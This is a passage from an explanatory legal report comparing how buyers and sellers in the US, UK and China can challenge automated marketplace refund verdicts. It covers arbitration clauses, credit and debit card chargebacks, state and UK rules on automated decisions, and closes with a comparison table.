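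A platform's terms may contain an arbitration clause that applies when a dissatisfied user tries to sue it. Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act makes such clauses enforceable unless there is a ground, such as fraud, that would invalidate any contract. The Act applies to consumer contracts as well as commercial ones. It contains no rule on AI and no general duty to give reasons.

In the leading case, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule against certain consumer contracts that banned class actions. Customers with small claims can therefore lose the chance to combine them in court.

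Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once. The large fees this creates can give the company a reason to settle. The tactic could work against a platform whose software repeated one mistake many times, but the lawyers would first have to find the affected customers.

The arbitration clause usually covers claims against the platform, but not necessarily a buyer's claim against another user, which may still go to a small-claims court. Many clauses also let customers bring small claims against the company in that court. The platform's own refund procedure is generally not arbitration, so its verdicts may not be subject to even the limited court review that applies to arbitration awards.

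Consumers rarely choose the arbitration body, because the company names it in the contract. In a proposed class action in an Arizona federal court, consumers accuse the American Arbitration Association (AAA) of monopolising the market for consumer arbitration services. The AAA has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

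The AAA's argument is somewhat persuasive, since the AAA doesn't sell the phones or write the terms of sale. But a company that selects the arbitration body for millions of customers may not choose the one they would prefer. This matters for AI because a consumer who distrusts one body's software cannot take the case to another. The lawsuit does not challenge the accuracy of automated awards, and a win for the consumers would not by itself give anyone a right to a human arbitrator.

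### Disputing the payment with the card issuer

A buyer who loses a dispute on a US marketplace may still be able to challenge a credit card charge with the card issuer, which is not bound by the platform's verdict. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, billing errors include charges for goods that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

The buyer must write to the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, the buyer can withhold the disputed amount. If the issuer rejects the claim, it must explain why and supply copies of its evidence on request. In this respect, the buyer has clearer rights against the issuer than against the marketplace that made the original decision.

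The official commentary on Regulation Z, which implements the Act, makes an exception for disputes about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted. State law determines what counts as acceptance. A buyer who tests the vacuum cleaner on delivery and immediately rejects it has a much better case than one who uses it for a month.

A second provision lets cardholders raise against the card issuer many of the claims they have against the seller, including claims about quality. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the seller. The purchase must also generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, though it is not always clear where an online purchase took place.

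Debit cards offer less protection than credit cards. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers errors such as unauthorised payments and wrong amounts. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. An authorised payment for a product that turns out to be broken does not count as an error. The buyer then depends on the card network's chargeback rules, which are contractual and often cover goods that do not match their description.

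None of these laws requires the card issuer to have a person decide the dispute. The marketplace's software could reject a buyer's claim and the issuer's software could then reject it too, although the issuer at least has different interests from the marketplace. The marketplace's terms may also close its own procedure to anyone who starts a chargeback, so the buyer should check them first.

Sellers have no matching right. A seller who won before the platform can still lose the money if the card issuer sides with the buyer, because the platform or payment company usually passes the loss on. Chargebacks correct some wrong verdicts against buyers but none against sellers. That partly offsets the bias of a system like *CyberJurors*, but it also gives dishonest buyers a second chance to get a refund.

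Chinese buyers can rarely turn to a credit card company in a dispute. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* explains that they pay overwhelmingly by bank debit or mobile wallet and the money goes to the platform, so they normally have to resolve the dispute with the platform. A good internal appeal therefore matters more in China than in a country where buyers can go to their card company.

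### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations come closest to the EU's rules on automated decisions. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for "significant decisions" have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology. They must then give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let people opt out. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the authority to change the result.

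The decision in a refund dispute is probably not a "significant decision". The definition covers decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. "Financial or lending services" includes transmitting funds, and a buyer could argue that a marketplace does this when it returns a payment. But denying a refund is different from refusing to provide a money-transfer service, so regulators would have to stretch the definition to include it.

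Automatically closing a seller's account may deny them a financial service if the account includes a wallet they use to receive and send money. The seller might then have rights over the closure but not over the three refund verdicts that caused it, much as under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The regulations also apply only when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if an employee understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and can change the decision. This test of human review is also useful for platforms that the regulations don't cover.

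Colorado's 2024 AI Act concerned "consequential decisions" in similar fields. The state postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it, before it took effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts on 1 January 2027. Like California's regulations, the new law concentrates on areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance, none of which includes refunds for household goods.

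### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept the EU's basic test for automated decisions but removed much of the prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make a significant automated decision on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the person explicitly consented, although strict conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health information.

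In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the arguments about a €30 refund also apply to a £30 one. Removing the prohibition mainly helps the operator, which can replace its human juries without arguing that software is necessary.

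An operator cannot avoid the rules by adding a token human check, because the human involvement has to be meaningful. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or which evidence they must see, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator can investigate and fine organisations for breaking data protection law, but it does not decide the consumer dispute itself.

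Separate regulations from 2015 require listed alternative dispute resolution bodies to give the parties the reasons for an outcome. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute approves many of these bodies on the government's behalf. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further and requires bodies that handle disputes between consumers and traders to be accredited unless they are exempt. This part of the Act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force, and the 2015 regulations continue to apply until then.

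Neither set of rules has an equivalent of the EU's new right to have a person review an ADR outcome that software helped to produce, and neither covers purchases from private sellers. The 2024 Act's rules on unfair commercial practices have applied since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them, so a platform that falsely told consumers that people checked its verdicts would be taking a considerable risk.

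Consumers in the UK can take a claim to court more easily than those in the United States. Under the Arbitration Act 1996 and an order made under it, an arbitration clause in a consumer contract is automatically unfair for claims of £5,000 or less. A marketplace therefore cannot use such a clause to keep a £30 claim out of the small-claims court, though the court fee may still deter the consumer from bringing it.

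Buyers have a narrower route through their payment provider. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller, but only for items that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Paying through a marketplace can also break the link between issuer and seller that the section requires. For cheaper items and debit card purchases, buyers depend on chargeback under the card network's rules. If the bank handles the claim badly, the buyer can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose final decision binds the bank if the buyer accepts it.

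### The three countries compared

The table shows the position in December 2026 for a refund verdict on a marketplace.

| Question | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the platform say that software decided? | No express rule; general duties of transparency | No general rule | Only if the decision is significant and solely automated |
| Can the losing party get reasons? | Yes, if the platform takes a measure against a user | Not from the platform; a credit card issuer must explain a refusal | Information about the decision, if it is significant and solely automated |
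| Can the losing party demand a person? | Yes, if only software handles an appeal against such a measure | No general right | Only if the decision is significant and solely automated |
| Who supervises? | Market regulators and the Cyberspace Administration | Federal Trade Commission and state authorities | Data protection regulator; Competition and Markets Authority for unfair practices |
| Do specific rules cover the platform's own process? | Yes, though private sellers may fall outside | No | No, only general consumer and data protection law |
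| Is there a route through the payment? | Rarely | Yes, for many credit card purchases | Yes, but the statutory right starts above £100 |

For a losing seller, the biggest difference is the Chinese right to a human decision on appeal. A business that has to repay a buyer can use this right even over a few yuan, while a UK company has no such right over any amount. Cheng's 40-minute appeal suggests that the right does little for a seller unless the person who hears the case watches the packing video.

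In the United States, how a buyer paid can matter more than any rule on AI once the buyer has lost a dispute. A buyer who paid by credit card and promptly rejected the product can ask the card issuer to review the dispute and explain its answer, but a buyer who paid by debit card has no comparable statutory right.
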